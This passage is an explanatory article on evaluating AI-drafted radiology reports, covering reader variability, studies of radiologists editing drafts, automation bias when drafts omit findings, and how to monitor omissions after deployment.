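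This kind of noise makes a verdict on a single report unreliable. Averaging over hundreds of reports removes most of it from a system's overall rate, but doesn't remove the effect of a reader's strictness. If a strict reader finds serious omissions in 20% of AI drafts and 22% of human reports, and a lenient reader finds them in 5% and 6%, the AI fails a 10% limit with the strict reader and passes with the lenient one. Both readers, however, find serious omissions slightly less often in the AI drafts.

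A pass mark should therefore compare AI and radiologist reports graded by the same readers. For example, the AI might pass only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its miss rate minus the radiologists' is below two percentage points. The evaluator should set that margin and the rule for combining readers' grades before grading begins.

A comparison with radiologists is easier to pass if the radiologists are tired or hurried. For urgent findings, the evaluator should therefore also set an absolute limit on the miss rate, using cases confirmed by CT or later treatment. Readers' strictness matters much less in these cases, because they only have to decide whether the report mentions a pneumothorax that the patient is known to have had.

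## Testing whether complete drafts lead to better diagnosis

The ordering doctor acts on the report the radiologist signs, not on the draft. A draft can therefore cover every required finding without improving care, either because it is hard to use or because the radiologist would have found everything anyway. An incomplete draft can do harm if the radiologist stops looking for what it leaves out. We need studies of radiologists working from drafts to find out which of these happens, and there are few good ones.

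### Completeness and usefulness

Suppose the draft for the central-line patient listed 14 findings, with the pneumothorax ninth, after the worn vertebrae and the calcified aorta. Its coverage would be 1, but the answer to the doctor's question would be in the middle of a list. The radiologist would also have to check the other 13 findings against the image. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which detections are true.

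Doctors who order scans look to the report's impression for a diagnosis and a next step. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compares three versions of the impression for 200 CT reports on cancer patients. The original radiologist wrote one, a commercial model fine-tuned on the cancer center's data wrote another, and a general-purpose language model given a detailed prompt wrote the third. Half of the 14 authors are affiliated with Rad AI, which sells software that drafts impressions.

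| | Radiologist | Fine-tuned model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Average number of items | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

Ten clinicians (four of them the original radiologists, three other radiologists and three oncologists) rated the impressions without knowing who or what had written them. Both groups of radiologists rated the general model's impressions slightly more complete than the other impressions (effect size 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1) but much less concise (at least 0.85).

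The radiologists generally preferred the less complete version. Among the original radiologists, the share who preferred their own impression to the general model's was 48.5 percentage points larger than the share who preferred the model's. Among the other radiologists, the gap was 28.7 points.

The oncologists had no significant preference. They found the longer impressions slightly clearer but no more useful, and thought any harm from them would be slightly less severe. The length that irritated radiologists did not seem to bother the doctors who would act on the report. To judge whether a report is useful, evaluators should therefore ask ordering doctors as well as radiologists.

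The study has too few raters to settle the question, though. Raters in the same group agreed moderately about conciseness (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all about correctness or clinical utility (−0.09 to 0.03). If raters agree no better than chance, their average ratings will seldom show a real difference. Ratings of potential harm were near the bottom of the scale for every version, but they are the raters' opinions, not patient outcomes.

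Completeness in this study also refers to coverage of the reported findings, not of the images. An impression summarizes what a radiologist has already reported, so a tumor that the radiologist overlooked on the CT would be missing from all three versions.

An evaluator of a drafting system can measure coverage on the findings section and judge the impression separately. The impression should answer the doctor's question, put the most urgent finding first and state the next step if there is one. Recording the position of the most urgent finding alone would catch the invented draft above, which covers every finding but lists the pneumothorax ninth.

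### Studies of radiologists working from drafts

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied drafts in routine care at Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals. An in-house model drafted reports on X-rays of any body part, and participating radiologists could open and edit the drafts in their usual software. The study compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote from drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they started using the model. Average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds.

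To check quality, other radiologists rated 400 reports written with drafts and 400 written without, not knowing which were which. They found no difference in clinical accuracy or omissions, but 400 reports per group is too few to reliably detect a modest difference. If 8% of reports had an omission, as in the Mayo Clinic study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups would extend about four percentage points either way. A rise from 8% to 11% would probably have gone undetected.

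The researchers also counted addenda, which are corrections to signed reports, and found 16 before the model's introduction and 17 after. Radiologists write an addendum only when someone notices a mistake, so this count is weak evidence about omissions that nobody noticed. The study was not randomized, and radiologists may have opened drafts more readily for simple X-rays. Eight of the 14 authors disclosed patents or patent applications, and the published article names no outside funder.

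The most direct evidence on omissions comes from another part of the same study. For 11 weeks, the software searched the drafts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, without showing its alerts to clinicians. Radiologists identified 33 in their signed reports, and the software had flagged 24 of them, or 73% (95% interval roughly 56% to 85%). For the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of these as small, suspected or uncertain, so most of the misses were subtle cases.

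The 33 do not include any pneumothorax that the radiologists also missed, so the true detection rate could be lower. But the software sometimes found what people had overlooked. In one case, a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, the patient went home from the emergency department, and the hospital called them back six hours later.

Aidoc's evaluation of First Read, its investigational drafting product, suggests a larger benefit. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the company's figures from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Subspecialist radiologists rated the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER without knowing which ones involved First Read.

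| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |

Aidoc emphasizes the relative reductions, 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-ray. In absolute terms, the drafts would prevent about one important discrepancy in every 50 CT scans and one in every 67 X-rays. That would be a substantial benefit if it holds up.

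The company calls the study preliminary. "Peer review" here means radiologists checking other radiologists' reports. Blinding keeps the reviewers' opinions of AI out of the ratings, but it doesn't make the two groups of cases comparable. If radiologists used First Read on easier scans, or if the most careful radiologists adopted it first, the gap could appear even if the drafts didn't help. The discrepancy rates also combine omissions with false findings, so they don't show whether radiologists caught findings the drafts left out.

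Smaller studies mostly found that drafts save time. In a retrospective study covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts by AIRead, the Korean model described earlier. With the drafts, they read faster and detected more pleural lesions and more cases of widened mediastinum. In a crossover study by Lemke and colleagues, covered in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, AI assistance made reading faster but not more accurate.

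*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study with a better design. Two junior radiologists independently reported every chest X-ray, one by editing an AI draft and the other without one. Reports written with drafts had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written without. Because both reports describe the same patient, easier cases cannot explain the difference, though they could at Northwestern. A senior radiologist revised the reports before anyone used them, so the difference was probably smaller in the reports that ordering doctors received.

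Only 15 of the 101 studies in the systematic review by Huang and colleagues in Beijing tested supervised drafting, while 66 tested systems that write reports without a human in the loop. The reviewers judged 72 studies to be at high risk of bias, 14 at serious risk and none at low risk. Only 36 studies reported any clinically relevant outcome, such as expert ratings, errors or reporting time, and these outcomes differed too much to combine. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for both safety and workload.

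The reviewed studies had mixed results on editing work. In one study of brain MRI, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. In a study of drafted impressions, radiologists spent longer editing the AI's text than radiologist-written text (18.3 vs. 12.2 seconds) and changed more words (12.3 vs. 5.7). The review excluded preprints and stopped searching in May 2026, so it does not include Aidoc's results.

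### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias could lead a radiologist to sign a draft that omits a nodule. So could anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A trainee's draft could anchor a radiologist just as a software draft could.

Some evidence suggests that the source of advice matters less than its content. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which people wrote all of the advice but researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Warnings may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

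The largest measured effects come from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. All of the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly:

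| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still did far worse with a wrong suggestion. The same review cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. A wrong grade also differs from an omission because it gives the reader something to disagree with.

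A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 comes closer to testing omissions. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six.

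False marks did much less damage. On 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This supports the earlier argument that omissions are more dangerous than false findings, since the readers rejected many wrong marks but did not make up for missing ones. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) concludes that a "clean" AI result may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer.

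The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds, down from 0.56. These changes are small compared with the drop in sensitivity of nearly half. Possibly, readers still looked at many of the cancers but judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them. If so, radiologists would have to commit to an opinion before opening the draft, because telling them to search the whole image would not be enough.

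In this small pilot, every reader worked unaided first and with the tool second, so other changes between the sessions could have contributed to the results. The researchers also built the test set so that the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Most importantly for drafting, the tool marked images rather than writing text. A fluent draft might be more persuasive than a missing mark, but *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies no study that tested this directly.

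### Drafts with planted errors

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the only experiment so far with errors planted in draft reports. Three readers, a board-certified radiologist and two residents, reported 20 chest CT scans. They edited an AI draft for half of the scans and a standard normal template for the other half, and the researchers varied which scans came with drafts.

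GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting findings from the original radiologist's report into a normal template. In half the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, including omissions and false findings. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

| | AI draft | Normal template |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 30 | 29 |
| Significant errors per report | 0.27 | 0.38 |
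| Median time | 435 seconds | 573 seconds |

The difference in errors was not statistically significant. The averages correspond to about 8 errors with drafts and 11 without. If the errors were independent, those counts would be compatible with drafts cutting the error rate by 70% or raising it by 75%. Only about 15 of the reports started from a draft with planted errors, and the researchers did not separately report how often readers caught an omission. The study therefore can't show whether radiologists miss more when a draft leaves something out.

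The comparison favors the drafts. A normal template omits every abnormality, and its readers knew that. The software also highlighted the abnormal findings in the drafts, which drew attention away from any that were missing. Since GPT-4 started from a normal template, a draft that omitted an effusion would probably still have contained the sentence "no pleural effusion", wrongly ruling it out. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

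A proper test of omissions could use scans whose findings a later CT or treatment has confirmed, with four versions of each case:

1. no draft;
2. a complete draft;
3. a draft that leaves out one important finding;
4. a draft that denies the same finding.

Each radiologist would see each scan once, with the versions balanced across radiologists. The main outcome would be whether the signed report contains the finding. The deception could be modeled on a mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, which kept the changes plausible but not obvious, and did not tell the readers.

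Omissions that frequent might make radiologists unusually suspicious of the drafts, but rarer ones make the study much longer. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% with 80% power, the evaluator needs about 200 readings with a planted omission and 200 without a draft. Ten radiologists could each read 20 scans whose drafts have an omission. If only 5% of drafts have one, each radiologist has to read 400 drafts, plus the scans without drafts.

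### How coverage affects the signed report

Until such a study exists, a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let c be the draft's coverage, a the chance that the radiologist reports a finding the draft includes, and s the chance that they report one the draft omits. Then

coverage of signed reports = c × a + (1 − c) × s

If the radiologist working alone reports a share u of the findings, drafts help overall only when

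c > (u − s) / (a − s)

The mammography study gives u = 0.71 and s = 0.39. Suppose that a is 0.90. The threshold is then 0.32/0.51 ≈ 0.63.

| Coverage of the draft | Coverage of the signed report | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.07 |
| 0.63 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | +0.16 |

These figures only illustrate the method, because they apply results for marks on mammograms to written drafts, and because a draft will tend to omit findings that radiologists also find hard. But they do show that a draft with a coverage of 0.50 could make diagnosis worse even if every sentence in it were true. If radiologists formed their own opinion first, so that s stayed at 0.71, drafts would help at any level of coverage.

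The value of s may also fall as drafts improve, because radiologists have less reason to check a system that is almost always right. Suppose coverage is 0.95 and s has dropped to 0.20. Coverage of the signed reports would still be about 0.87, well above the 0.71 for radiologists working alone. But if the draft omitted a finding, the signed report would have an 80% chance of omitting it too, compared with 29% for a radiologist working alone. Average coverage may not show this, so the evaluator should report the results for omitted findings separately, especially urgent ones.

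### Monitoring after deployment

Once a hospital uses a drafting system, the easiest check is to compare each draft with the signed report, since the software already stores both. The draft probably omitted any finding that the radiologist added. Extracting the findings from both versions and counting the additions by significance tier is better than counting changed words. At Northwestern, the median number of word changes, as a share of the draft's length, was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays, but many of these changes may be matters of style.

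However, this comparison misses every omission that the radiologist accepted. Suppose a hospital's X-rays include 100 pneumothoraces a year and the drafts report 90 of them. Radiologists check the drafts carefully in the first year but have come to trust them by the third.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the draft | 90 | 90 |
| Added by the radiologist | 6 | 2 |
| Missing from both | 4 | 8 |
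| Apparent coverage of the drafts | 90/96 = 0.94 | 90/92 = 0.98 |
| True coverage of the drafts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Coverage of the signed reports | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Twice as many patients have an unreported pneumothorax, even though the drafts appear from the edit log to have improved. A falling edit rate is therefore ambiguous. A sudden rise is easier to interpret and a good reason to investigate a software update or a new scanner.

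To find what both the AI draft and the signed report missed, radiologists have to reread a sample of scans, listing what they see before opening either one. A purely random sample is inefficient. *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, from the European Society of Radiology, describes software that compares finished reports with the X-rays. Reviewers confirmed clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1% of 25,104 X-rays, mostly nodules, pneumothoraces and consolidations. At that rate, rereading 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays would turn up about one with a missed finding.

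The evaluator can find more omissions by concentrating on the scans most likely to contain them. These include scans where a second AI model disagrees with the signed report, where the patient later had a CT or an unplanned return to hospital, or where a radiologist signed the draft within seconds. The second model should come from a different developer, so that it is less likely to overlook the same findings as the first. It should also run after the radiologist signs, as in the ESR study, so that it doesn't influence the first reading. The evaluator still needs a smaller random sample, because only that sample can be used to estimate the overall miss rate.

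Hospitals could also withhold the draft for a small random share of scans, perhaps 2%, and have rereaders check these alongside scans with drafts. If omissions become more common with drafts than without, the hospital would know that its radiologists are relying on the drafts too heavily. This would separate the effect of drafts from other changes over time more cleanly than Northwestern's comparison with earlier reports.

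Regulators' monitoring requirements are more general. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance for as long as it is in use. US rules require them to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that involve their devices. These incident reports depend on someone noticing a failure. If a nodule is missing from both the draft and the signed report, there is no edit or incident report, and the nodule may go unnoticed until a later scan shows that it has grown.
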